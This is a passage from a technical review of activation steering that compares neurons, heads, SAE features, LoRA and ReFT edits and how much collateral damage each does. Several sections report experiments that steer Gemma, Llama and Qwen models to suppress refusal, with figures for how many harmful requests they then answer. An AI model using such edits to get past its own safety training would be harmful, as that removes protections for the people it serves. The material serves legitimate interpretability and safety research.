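The number of layers matters as well. When Heyman and Vandeputte trained one vector for every layer instead of a single vector, the score in the 9B model rose from 0.903 to 1.053. In the 2B model it rose from 0.311 to 0.783. They then let the strength depend on the activation, so that the edit is strong on some tokens and absent on others:

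$$h' = h + \alpha \max(0,\; h \cdot w + b)\, v .$$

Here $v$ is the steering vector, which is trained together with the weights $w$ and the number $b$. Applied at all layers, this edit scored 1.120 in the 9B model and 0.871 in the 2B model, against 1.075 and 0.731 for prompting. In Qwen2.5-32B, the best single vector in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* scored 1.102 on 100 concepts, against 1.060 for prompting. Prompting therefore no longer beats every edit, at least on this benchmark.

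Adding directions within each layer seems to help less than intervening on more layers. *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) compares one constant vector per layer with LoRA. On AxBench's 500 concepts in Gemma 2 2B, the constant vectors scored 0.867 and rank-8 LoRA scored 0.914. On 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks in 18 models, the constant vectors averaged 0.746 accuracy and LoRA 0.745, although LoRA trained over 200 times as many parameters in one of the models. Raising LoRA's rank from 1 to 64 changed accuracy by only 0.003.

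LoRA scored 0.914 in Gröger and colleagues' tests, far above the 0.64 that Wu and colleagues measured in the same model. Gröger and colleagues tuned the learning rates, which may explain some of the difference. A weak baseline can make a comparison between methods as misleading as a weak SAE label can.

Results on AxBench may not carry over to other kinds of behaviour. Heyman and Vandeputte also steered Gemma 2 9B to follow formatting rules that were missing from the prompt. Without steering, replies followed the rules 11.4 percent of the time, and a constant vector at one layer raised this to only 13.4 percent. Letting the strength vary between tokens raised it to 66.1 percent at one layer and 71.9 percent at all layers. Prompting was still better, at 85.7 percent. For these rules, varying the strength between tokens made a large difference that comparing one direction with another unit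 could not have shown.

### What a fair comparison must hold equal

A study that compares units has to control everything else that affects the score.

- All methods should use the same labelled examples. In AxBench, the main SAE method used none.
- The same optimiser should fit every edit. Ernst and colleagues came close to this with Distributed Sparse Interventions, where optimised edits to 64 coordinates worked almost as well as optimised edits to thousands.
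- Every method should be able to use the same layers and token positions. Otherwise, a comparison between neurons in all layers and a steering vector in one layer is partly a comparison between many layers and one.
- Each method should have the same number of attempts to find a good strength, over the same range of relative edit sizes.
- The edits should set the same number of values. The relevant count is how many numbers the fitting procedure can choose independently, not how many coordinates change.

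The last condition is the hardest to meet. After someone computes a difference in means or picks an SAE feature, they only have to set its strength. In Gemma 2 9B, a trained vector has 3,584 free parameters, and a rank-4 LoReFT edit has about 28,700. If the trained vector works better, its extra parameters could be the reason.

The results should also include every behaviour the study set out to test. If a method finds no usable unit for a behaviour, that should count as a failure.

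### A test for one behaviour

Suppose we want to know which unit is best for making Gemma 2 9B reply in verse. The model has 42 layers, all with published SAEs. In the following test, we take fixed directions from each unit and give every edit the same number of adjustable strengths.

1. Ask the model 300 questions, once with a request for prose and once with a request for verse, and save both replies. Use 150 pairs to find the edits, 50 to tune them and 100 to test them.
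2. Build a pool of candidate directions for each unit, using all layers. For neurons, these are the vectors that they write to the residual stream, and for SAE features they are the decoder directions. For a head, take the difference between its mean outputs on verse and prose, mapped into the stream. For the whole activation, take the difference in means at each layer. For low-rank subspaces, take the main directions in which the paired differences vary. Scale all candidates to the typical length of an activation at their layer.
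3. On the prompts that ask for prose, compute the gradient of the log-probability of the verse reply minus that of the prose reply. Rank the candidates by how strongly a small step along each would raise this difference, and keep the best $K$.
4. Fit one strength for each of the $K$ directions, with the same loss and the same number of training steps for every unit. At layer $\ell$, the edit is

$$h_\ell' = h_\ell + \sum_{k \text{ at layer } \ell} \alpha_k d_k ,$$

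and it applies to the same token positions in every case.

5. Multiply all strengths by a common factor, chosen from the same ten values on the tuning questions. Then have a judge score the replies to the test questions.
6. Repeat the test for $K = 1$, 4 and 16, and with several random divisions of the questions.

The pools differ greatly in size, since this model has about 600,000 MLP neurons but only 42 layers. A larger pool is more likely to contain a good direction by chance, so each pool needs a control with as many random directions in each layer as the pool has. These could be differences between the model's activations on unrelated texts, which are more realistic than directions drawn uniformly from the whole space.

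The random directions must go through the same ranking and fitting as the real ones. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) replaced the directions from its SAE with 16 randomly chosen steering vectors and put them through the same filter. The vectors that passed also scored well, because the filter selected for much the same property that the score measured. Comparing the SAE with unfiltered random vectors would have made the filter's effect look like the SAE's.

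If SAE features beat their random control by a wide margin and neurons barely beat theirs, that would be good evidence that features are the better source of directions for verse. If the random controls work as well as the real units at $K = 16$, most of the effect comes from the fitting, and the choice of unit hardly matters. Training one unrestricted vector per layer on the same examples would also help, because it would show how far all the units fall short of what constant edits can achieve.

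If one unit did best at $K = 1$ and another at $K = 16$, the best unit would depend on how complex an edit one is willing to make. The test would also need repeating for other behaviours, and edits that depend on the activation, such as LoReFT, would need a separate comparison. To compare side effects, one would first have to match the units on target effect.

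## Which unit does least collateral damage

A model steered to mention coffee may become worse at arithmetic or more willing to help with a crime, even if its replies stay fluent and relevant. AxBench would not detect this, because the only side effects it measures are those on fluency and relevance. To find out which unit does the least collateral damage, researchers have to test behaviours the edit was not meant to change.

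### How researchers measure damage

Researchers usually check for collateral damage by running a general benchmark such as MMLU with and without the edit. They also measure fluency, either with a judge model or with perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the text low probability. Other tests cover unrelated behaviours, such as whether a model steered to refuse less also flatters users more. To test safety, researchers count how many harmful requests the model answers and how many harmless ones it refuses.

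A broader measure compares the next-token probabilities without the edit, $p$, and with it, $p'$, on prompts where the edit should change nothing:

$$D = \sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{p'(t)} .$$

The KL divergence detects changes that nobody thought to test for, but it doesn't measure whether they matter. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists it among the alternatives to benchmarks and notes that most evaluations report only the change in score on a particular dataset.

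Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, combine eleven measures, including knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. They divide each change by the range of its scale and average the results, so a composite of 0.10 means an average loss of a tenth of the scale. When they ranked steering methods on each measure separately, the rankings often differed. In particular, the ranking by false refusals correlated weakly or negatively with most of the others. A good MMLU score is therefore little evidence that an edit is harmless.

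### Why the target effect must be equal

A very weak edit does almost no damage. AUSteer, whose developers argued that steering fewer coordinates works better, is an example. When Yang and colleagues tried to use it to make Gemma 2 9B express a concept, editing ten coordinates lowered fluency by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 2, but it did not raise the score for expressing the concept.

A fair comparison requires varying each method's strength, plotting damage against target effect, and comparing the curves at the same target effect. Comparing ratios of benefit to damage isn't enough, because the ratio can change with strength. Suppose one method raises the target score by 0.5 and lowers MMLU by 1 point, while another raises the target score by 1 and lowers MMLU by 4 points. The first has the better ratio. But if the target effect is proportional to strength and damage grows with the square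 of strength, the second method at half strength also raises the target score by 0.5 and lowers MMLU by 1 point, so the two are equally good at that level.

Using equal steering strength doesn't make the comparison fair either. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that an SAE feature with many similar features around it reaches a given level of refusal at a much lower strength than an isolated one, because steering it also activates its neighbours. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* instead compares edits that shift the output probabilities by the same amount. This holds the total disturbance fixed and shows how much of it goes into the target.

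### Minimising the damage of one edit

Many different edits can achieve the same target effect. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, treat the choice among them as an optimisation problem. They represent every concept that should stay unchanged as a direction $f$. An edit that moves the activation from $h$ to $x$ changes the reading along $f$ by $f \cdot (x-h)$, and the collateral damage is the average squared change:

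$$J(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[(f \cdot (x-h))^2\big] = (x-h)^{\top}\,\Sigma\,(x-h), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[f f^{\top}] .$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ determines how much collateral damage a shift in each direction does. In real models concepts cluster, so a shift towards a cluster disturbs many of them at once. Nguyen and colleagues argue that standard steering methods implicitly assume concepts are spread evenly across all directions, in which case only the length of the shift would matter.

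Nobody has a full list of a model's concepts, so $\Sigma$ has to be estimated. An SAE dictionary could supply the directions, but this would take a good SAE for every layer and would ignore the fact that features occur together. The researchers instead use the second moment of the activations on ordinary text,

$$\Sigma_{\text{ref}} = \mathbb{E}[h h^{\top}] ,$$

which they compute from 100,000 tokens of web text at each place they edit. Moving along a direction is then costly if activations are usually large along it, whether positive or negative.

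This replacement has a drawback for safety. A concept that rarely comes up in web text adds little to $\Sigma_{\text{ref}}$, so disturbing it incurs almost no penalty. The concepts a model needs to recognise a request for weapons instructions may be this rare. One can estimate the matrix from other text, but only after deciding what needs protection.

The optimisation works with activations scaled to length 1. It fixes the cosine between the edited activation and the target direction $d$ at a chosen value $\alpha$:

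$$\min_x\; J(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x\rVert = 1, \;\; d \cdot x = \alpha .$$

If $d$ is the north pole of a globe, the allowed points form a circle of latitude. When all directions cost the same, the best point is the one we reach by rotating $h$ straight towards $d$, a method called Slerp:

$$x_0 = \alpha d + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\;\frac{h - (d\cdot h)\,d}{\lVert h - (d\cdot h)\,d\rVert} .$$

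When costs differ, no such formula exists. The researchers' method, COAST, starts at $x_0$ and moves along the latitude in whichever direction reduces $J$ fastest. They prove that this leads to the global minimum if the steps are infinitely small. In the experiments, they take a single step, then scale the result back to the activation's original length.

A three-coordinate example shows the difference. Let $d = (1, 0, 0)$, $h = (0, 0.6, 0.8)$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, and suppose that moving along the third coordinate costs nine times as much as moving along either of the others. Slerp gives $(0.6, 0.48, 0.64)$, with a damage of

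$$0.6^2 + 0.12^2 + 9 \times 0.16^2 \approx 0.60 .$$

The least damaging point on the latitude is about $(0.6, 0.32, 0.73)$, with a damage of 0.48. It has the same component along $d$ as Slerp's point and lies slightly further from $h$ (0.66 against 0.63), but it leaves the coordinate where changes do the most damage mostly unchanged. One step of COAST at the published step size closes about half the gap between Slerp's damage and the minimum.

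Nguyen and colleagues tested the method by suppressing refusal in four models. The target effect was the share of harmful requests that the model answered, and they measured damage on six benchmarks with 100 questions each. When ordinary vector addition got Gemma 2 9B to answer 30 to 40 percent of harmful requests, it lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percent. At the same success rate, accuracy was up to 20 percent higher with COAST than with vector addition.

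However, Slerp did almost as well. The table gives percentages averaged over all steering strengths.

| Model | Harmful requests answered, Slerp | Harmful requests answered, COAST | Benchmark accuracy, Slerp | Benchmark accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.68 | 54.76 | 60.10 | 60.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.67 | 52.13 | 65.95 | 65.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.28 | 19.48 | 71.88 | 72.17 |
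| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.64 | 6.93 | 71.41 | 71.39 |

Most of the advantage over vector addition must therefore come from what COAST and Slerp share. Both preserve the activation's length, and both set each token's target cosine with $d$ to $\alpha$ times the absolute value of its current cosine, so a token that has little to do with refusal hardly changes. The new metric contributes little, perhaps because a single step uses only part of it.

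The study also reports a correlation below −0.9 between $J$ and accuracy on each of the six benchmarks for Qwen2.5 14B. Each data point is one method at one strength. Stronger edits raise $J$ and lower accuracy, so the length of the shift might predict accuracy nearly as well as $J$ does.

Every method in these experiments edits one direction at each of the same places, so the results don't show which unit does least collateral damage. But the formula for $J$ applies to any edit that adds a vector, whether the vector comes from a neuron, a head or an SAE feature. In the two-coordinate example, which edit was more precise depended on where the model stored the information that should be preserved, and $\Sigma$ estimates this.

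### Forecasting side effects

A single number for damage doesn't show which behaviours will change. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured which of 67 behaviours changed in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B.

1. They computed a difference in means for each behaviour and kept those that reliably changed the behaviour itself. This left 52, 52 and 47 directions.
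2. They added each direction at a middle layer, at five strengths, while the model answered 96 prompts four times each. The range of strengths was the widest that did not make the text degenerate.
3. A judge model rated each reply on all 67 behaviours, most of them on a scale from 1 to 4.
4. For each pair of behaviours, they fitted a line to the ratings. Its slope $M_{ij}$ is the effect of steering behaviour $i$ on behaviour $j$.

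Between 33 and 50 percent of pairs showed a significant effect, or 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths. In a small control, random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. The side effects therefore seem to come from what the directions represent rather than from the disturbance itself.

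One pattern explained about 64 percent of the variation in steering's effects. Steering mostly made replies either longer and more explanatory or shorter, and many other ratings changed along with this. Removing the pattern left about half of the significant effects.

The effects were often asymmetric. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. When both effects in a pair were significant, they had opposite signs in 18 to 26 percent of cases.

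The common practice of comparing steering vectors for similarity cannot detect such cases, because the cosine between two vectors is the same in either order. In the best of five variants, similarity explained at most 23 percent of the variance in the effects on behaviours held out from the fit. Similarity to the refusal direction, which some researchers use as a safety check, also predicted the effect on refusal poorly.

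Asymmetric side effects between two behaviours are easy to explain if the model writes each behaviour along one direction and reads it along another. Suppose steering adds $v_A = (1, 0)$ for behaviour A and $v_B = (0.6, 0.8)$ for behaviour B, while later layers read A along $r_A = (1, -1)$ and B along $r_B = (0.5, 1)$. Each vector raises its own behaviour, and the cosine between them is 0.6. Steering towards A raises B, because $v_A \cdot r_B = 0.5$, but steering towards B lowers A, because $v_B \cdot r_A = -0.2$.

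Ong and colleagues base their forecasts on the same idea and need only unsteered replies. They train a linear probe $r_j$ for each behaviour, which predicts the judge's rating from the activation four or five layers after the edit. They also fit a matrix $W$ that predicts this later activation from the one at the edited layer. The forecast is

$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i) \cdot r_j .$$

Here $W v_i$ estimates what the steering vector becomes by the later layer, and the probe uses this to estimate the vector's effect on behaviour $j$. Training uses at most 2,039 replies per model, whereas measuring all the effects took about 128,000.

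The forecasts are useful for deciding what to test but too inaccurate to replace the tests. For a new steering vector, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for plain cosine similarity. Measurement noise would limit even a perfect forecast to 0.83 to 0.91. For the 10 percent of effects with the strongest predictions, the forecasts got the sign right 68 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common sign. These figures cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could detect well.

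The forecasts were worse at predicting the size of an effect. Some behaviours react to almost any steering, and ranking behaviours by their average reaction identified the largest effects better than the forecasts did. Using the model's actual activations after steering instead of $W v_i$ improved the results only slightly, so most of the error comes from the probes. The ratings are also uncertain, because when a person rated replies for 15 of the behaviours, agreement with the judge met the researchers' standard for only four.

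### Do SAE features avoid side effects?

If each SAE feature represented one concept, steering with one feature should not affect other concepts. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) gives this as a reason to build steering vectors from a few features instead of a difference in means, but presents it as an expectation rather than a finding.

Two studies from 2024 had already found side effects. Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic steered 29 bias and ideology features in Claude 3 Sonnet. At moderate strengths, this shifted the model's biases without much loss of general ability, but some features also changed biases unrelated to their labels. O'Brien and colleagues amplified refusal features in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. The model then resisted more jailbreaks but did worse on general benchmarks, even on harmless questions unrelated to refusal.

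Later work helps explain why sparse edits can still interfere with each other. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) built steering vectors for five traits of an AI agent, including autonomy and persistence, from SAE features. Of the 16,384 features, 48 accounted for half of the autonomy vector's squared length. The five vectors were nearly perpendicular, with a largest cosine of 0.086. Even so, steering one trait changed others, because different edits led to much the same overall behaviour. This agrees with the finding that similarity between directions poorly predicts side effects.

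SAEs may be more useful for measuring an edit's side effects than for making the edit. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) measures how steering changes the activity of SAE features and looks for vectors that activate the intended feature with fewer side effects. Liu and colleagues describe the method as, at its core, a linear approximation of these effects. The 2024 paper's tests used only the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and did not cover safety or general ability.

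### Benchmarks of side effects

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, tested five methods that steer along directions in the residual stream. They tried to suppress refusal, reduce hallucination or reduce bias in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and measured the effect on other kinds of behaviour. Their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is

$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} (y'_k - y_k)^2} ,$$

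where $y_k$ and $y'_k$ are the scores on unrelated test $k$ before and after steering. It counts improvements as well as losses.

Reasoning scores hardly changed, with entanglement below 2 percent in every case. Social behaviours such as sycophancy changed much more, as did moral and political judgements. Reducing hallucination shifted Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. General benchmarks of reasoning or knowledge may therefore miss the most common side effects of steering.

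Siu and colleagues normally rejected any edit that changed the next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by a KL divergence above 0.1. Without this filter, suppressing refusal worked better, but entanglement often more than doubled. Applying the refusal edit only to prompts whose activations resembled a reference brought entanglement back down to nearly its filtered level, without weakening the suppression or changing the unit of intervention. This worked less well for bias, because ordinary prompts looked too similar to the ones that should trigger the edit.

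Yang and colleagues made the broadest comparison of units, testing 23 methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The table shows some of their results for the 9B model on 50 concepts, with each method at the strength that gave it its best overall score. All three measures range from 0 to 2.

| Method | What it edits | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUSteer | Ten coordinates | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
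| SAE feature | One direction, one layer | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Difference in means | One direction, one layer | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| ReFT-r1 | One direction, one layer | 1.24 | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| LoReFT | Four directions in each of four layers | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Trained to imitate a prompt | One direction, one layer, variable strength | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Trained to imitate a prompt | One direction in every layer, variable strength | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
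| Prompting | The prompt | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

On the composite of all eleven measures, no activation edit achieved a higher concept score than prompting without doing more damage. This held for over 99.8 percent of a million weightings of the measures drawn uniformly at random.

Tests in English may understate the damage. With prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, ReFT-r1's gain in concept score stayed the same, but its loss of relevance rose from 0.91 to 1.27.

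### Whether smaller units do less damage

No study has shown that smaller units do less damage when the effect on the target is equal. The closest evidence is in the table, where three methods happen to have nearly the same effect, between 1.22 and 1.24. ReFT-r1 and the single-layer edit that imitates a prompt both add one direction at layer 20, yet ReFT-r1 reduces relevance almost three times as much. LoReFT uses more directions and layers but does about as little damage as the prompt-imitating edit.

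The edit to every layer has a larger effect than any of these three and does less damage on both measures. In the 2B model, it also does better than its single-layer version in all three columns. Spreading an edit over many layers can be safer than making it in one, perhaps because each layer then needs only a small change.

Some evidence supports the other side. Siu and colleagues suppressed refusal with several methods, including one that removes a direction throughout the model and one that edits it at a single layer. The single-layer method had the better ratio of effect to entanglement, 7.9 against 6.7 in Llama and 9.7 against 4.6 in Qwen. But it also moves the activation to a typical value for harmless prompts instead of setting its component along the direction to zero, which may explain the difference. Comparing ratios also doesn't ensure that the methods were compared at the same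 size of effect.

Results for heads and coordinates are no clearer. The MMLU results for Generative Causal Mediation are, if anything, evidence against small sets of heads. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, AUSteer had too little effect to show how much damage steering coordinates does. However, that comparison tested adding concepts to a reply, and AUSteer's developers had designed and tuned it for question answering.

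There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that smaller units are inherently better. An edit to the whole activation can add the same vector to the residual stream as an edit to one neuron or head, so if we could find the best edit of each kind, the larger unit would never do worse. A smaller unit can do better only by making a good edit easier to find, for example because it leaves less room to overfit the training examples.

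The proposed test of verse in Gemma 2 9B could settle this for one behaviour with a small change. Experimenters would adjust each unit's strength until, say, 70 percent of replies were in verse, instead of choosing its best strength. They would then compare the units on MMLU, harmful requests and a range of unrelated behaviours.

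## Whether a unit that is easy to interpret is good for control

Knowing what a unit represents might help people choose better edits and foresee their side effects. But researchers call a unit interpretable for at least three different reasons:

- It has a clear label. Given a short description of the unit, a person or a language model can predict which texts will activate it.
- It detects a concept. Its value shows whether the concept is present.
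- Its effect makes sense. Changing the unit changes the output in the way its description would lead us to expect.

A unit can be easy to interpret, good for detection, or good for control without being all three. A feature that responds only to the comma after "however" is easy to label but has little use for detection. A classifier that reads a whole activation might detect false statements even though nobody can say what it responds to. Later layers may ignore both the feature and whatever the classifier responds to, in which case changing them has no effect on the output. Arad and colleagues found that few SAE features both respond to a word and make the model write it.

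### Clear labels and strong effects

In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared MLP neurons with SAE features as units for studying factual knowledge in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They scored labels by asking GPT-4o-mini to predict each unit's activations and correlating the predictions with the real activations. They measured effects by setting the most active units to zero and recording the proportional drop in the correct answer's probability.

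| Unit | Label score, 2B | Probability lost, 2B | Label score, 9B | Probability lost, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the stream after the MLP | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Features of the stream after attention | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Features of the MLP activations | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| MLP neurons | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.43 |

The last two rows give the fairest comparison because they describe the same activations, and features score higher on both measures. But clear labels don't guarantee strong effects. In the 2B model, the features after attention had a label score almost three times that of neurons but a slightly smaller effect. The method also favours features somewhat, because zeroing one removed whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct as well.

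Chen and colleagues also split the MLP activations using two standard statistical methods (independent and principal component analysis) and random directions. In the 9B model, the label scores were 0.64 for the SAE, 0.30 and 0.20 for the statistical methods, and −0.04 for random directions. The shares of probability lost followed the same order, at 78, 52, 41 and 3 percent.

Features were better at detection too. The researchers took the units associated with five kinds of fact, such as a person's employer, and varied the share of such facts in the input from 0 to 100 percent. The features' average activity rose steadily with this share. The neurons were already active when the input contained no such facts, and their activity changed little as the share rose.

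Chen and colleagues taught the models 1,500 invented private facts and then tried to erase them by zeroing weights. The 2B model failed 81 percent of the private questions after the feature-based edit and 62 percent after the neuron-based edit. On reworded questions, the figures were 77 and 25 percent. The model still answered 60 percent of unrelated questions correctly after the feature-based edit, compared with 19 percent after the neuron-based edit. But the neuron-based edit zeroed whole columns of a weight matrix, while the feature-based edit could zero individual entries, so the advantage may come from the finer edit and not from the features' clearer meaning.

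### A comparison of 90 sparse autoencoders

Neurons and features differ in many ways besides their labels. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied only SAE features and tested whether SAEs with clearer features also steer better. They trained 90 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 3B, using five architectures and six levels of sparsity. To score interpretability, they had a language model describe a feature and then predict which new texts would activate it. They measured steering with the AxBench score on 100 features per SAE.

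Kendall's coefficient between the SAEs' rankings by interpretability and by steering performance was 0.298, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. If there are no ties, this coefficient is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. So if we pick two of these SAEs at random, the more interpretable one steers better about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

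Sparsity may explain part of this. When Wang and colleagues compared SAEs only within groups of similar sparsity, the average coefficient fell to 0.17 and its confidence interval included zero. The coefficient was 0.54 for the sparsest group, with about 50 active features per token, and slightly negative for the two densest groups.

The researchers then selected features by how much amplifying them changes the model's confidence in its next token. They measured confidence from the probabilities $p_j$ of the $k$ most likely tokens:

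$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j .$$

The researchers read a low value as high confidence, which isn't always right. With $k = 2$, two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 each give 0.69, while tokens with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01 give 2.3. This does not affect the selection, because they ranked features by the size of the change in either direction. The selected features had average steering scores of 0.29 to 0.40 in the three models, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 without selection and 0.23 to 0.29 with the output score. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, since the researchers tried several subsets for each SAE and kept the one that steered best.

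The study reports that the link between interpretability and steering disappears after selection. But the coefficient behind this claim, −0.07, relates interpretability to the percentage gain from selection, so it shows only that interpretability doesn't predict which SAEs gain the most. Suppose selection raises a clear SAE's score from 0.2 to 0.4 and an unclear one's from 0.1 to 0.2. Both gain 100 percent, but the clear SAE still steers twice as well. The study also compares averages over whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether the clearest features within one SAE are the best for steering.

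### Detecting a concept and producing it

A researcher who chooses a concept in advance and builds a direction for it may not need a label, but still needs to know whether the best direction for detecting the concept is also the best for producing it. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) tested this on 15 tasks in ten models of 70 million to 9 billion parameters.

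Each example pairs two possible words in the same context, such as "she" and "he". For each pair, the method computes a signal $F_i$ for the word that really occurs and $A_i$ for the alternative, and averages the differences:

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i o_i\,(F_i - A_i),$$

where $o_i$ is 1 or −1, so that all differences point towards the same concept. If the signal is the activation at the word itself, $d$ is an ordinary difference in means. The signal can also be the gradient of the model's loss on that word, taken with respect to either the activation or the weights. Drechsel and Herbold tested a small trained encoder and decoder as an alternative to averaging, but it usually made detection worse.

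Activation values worked best for detection, but gradients worked best for intervention. The strongest interventions used gradients to change the weights. Even when the edit was an ordinary addition to the activations, using gradients had roughly twice the effect of using a difference in means. Every edit had to keep a measure of general language modelling at or above 99 percent of its original value, so the larger effects didn't come from damaging the model more.

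The best direction for detecting a feature may not be the best one for controlling the output. Suppose the average activations for "she" and "he" differ by $\Delta = (3, 0.5)$, and the gradient of the score for "she" is $g = (0.1, 2)$. The two words differ most in the first coordinate, but the score hardly depends on it. A step of length 1 along $\Delta$ raises the score by 0.43, while the same step along $g$ raises it by 2.0. But $\Delta$ is better for detection, because the averages lie 3.04 apart along it and only 0.65 apart along $g$. In both cases, the worse direction achieves 21 percent of what the better one does. This ratio is the cosine between $\Delta$ and $g$, so one direction is best for both only when the two point the same way.

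But three features of the design favour gradients. The intervention score is the change in probability of the same word whose loss supplied the gradient. The activation method reads the word after it has appeared, whereas steering has to act before the model writes it. The researchers also chose the layer for each direction by how well the direction detected the concept there, and without this choice most of the activation gradients' advantage disappeared.

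SAE features had the smallest average effect of all methods, shifting the target's probability by 5 percentage points. Selecting them from activations before the target word raised this to 7.5 points, still far below the gradient methods, so the position used for selection explains only part of their weak effect. Drechsel and Herbold measured effects only on the next word. Gradients might have less of an advantage for a behaviour that develops over a whole reply.

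### Steering without a readable answer

Billa used the logit lens to predict where steering works. The lens applies the model's final readout to the activation $h_\ell$ at an earlier layer:

$$\hat y_\ell = \text{Norm}(h_\ell)\, W_U + b_U .$$

Here $\text{Norm}$ is the model's final normalisation step, and $W_U$ and $b_U$ turn the result into one score per token. If "Paris" scores highly at layer 20, it already seems likely that the model will answer "Paris".

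In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) expected steering to fail wherever the lens couldn't decode the answer. Nadaf tested this on 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or giving a word's plural, in six Llama, Gemma and Mistral models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each task, Nadaf subtracted the average activation on prompts without worked examples from the average on prompts with them, then added the difference to the activations on prompts without examples. The lens counted as successful if, at some layer, its top ten tokens included the correct one on more than 10 percent of unsteered prompts, and steering did if accuracy exceeded 10 percent.

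| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens succeeds | 58 | 3 |
| Lens fails | 10 | 1 |

Steering worked in 95 percent of the cases where the lens could read the answer and in 91 percent of those where it could not. The lens was therefore almost useless for predicting whether steering would work, though the second figure is rough because the lens failed in only 11 cases. For capitals in the Llama 3.1 8B base model, steering at layer 4 gave 88 percent accuracy, while the lens never exceeded 5.6 percent. Nadaf writes that steering accuracy matches or exceeds lens accuracy for every task and model, but the three cases in the upper right contradict this.

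The steering vectors were just as hard to read. When Nadaf applied the readout to them, the top 50 tokens were mostly unrelated fragments, even for vectors with over 90 percent accuracy, which extends an observation by Todd and colleagues. This is probably because such a vector sets the task and the later layers work out the answer. The vector might mean "name the capital", whereas the lens is used to detect "Paris". This would also explain why Billa, who steered towards particular answers, found that the lens predicts steering well.

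But some of the gap may come from the scoring. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's own output, so a failure at every layer means the unsteered model rarely had the answer among its ten most likely next tokens. Steering usually got credit if the answer appeared anywhere in the next five tokens. If the model wrote a quotation mark before "Paris", steering would pass and the lens could fail.

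Nadaf trained a stronger decoder, a small neural network, to read the answers, and compared it with a control that learned randomly reassigned answers. The network recovered the answer in five of the ten cases where only steering had worked. The control mattered most for the colours of objects, where the network had the right colour in its top ten over 80 percent of the time but the control did at least as well, because there are few colours to choose from.

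### Where a fact is and where to edit it

A similar dispute began earlier in research on changing facts by editing weights. A method called causal tracing locates a fact in three steps.

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the subject's embeddings, so that it no longer answers "Seattle".
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved activations at one token and a few neighbouring layers.

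The tracing effect is how much the restoration raises the probability of the right answer:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{noisy subject, restored}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{noisy subject}).$$

On average, the early and middle MLP layers have large effects at the last token of the subject. ROME rewrites a fact by changing one MLP layer, chosen on the basis of this result.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing predicts editing success for individual facts. They replaced 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly with false ones. At layer 6, the usual choice, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

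ROME's average success was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. But the result also held for other measures of success and other editing methods. The researchers then tried four other goals: erasing a fact, strengthening it, restoring the answer the model gives to a noisy prompt, and forcing the right answer on a noisy prompt. Tracing explained at most 3.2 percentage points of extra variance in success at any of these goals. It explained the most for forcing the right answer, the goal most similar to tracing itself.

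Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model adds at other layers. If so, finding where a fact normally passes through the model is a different problem from finding where an edit would work.

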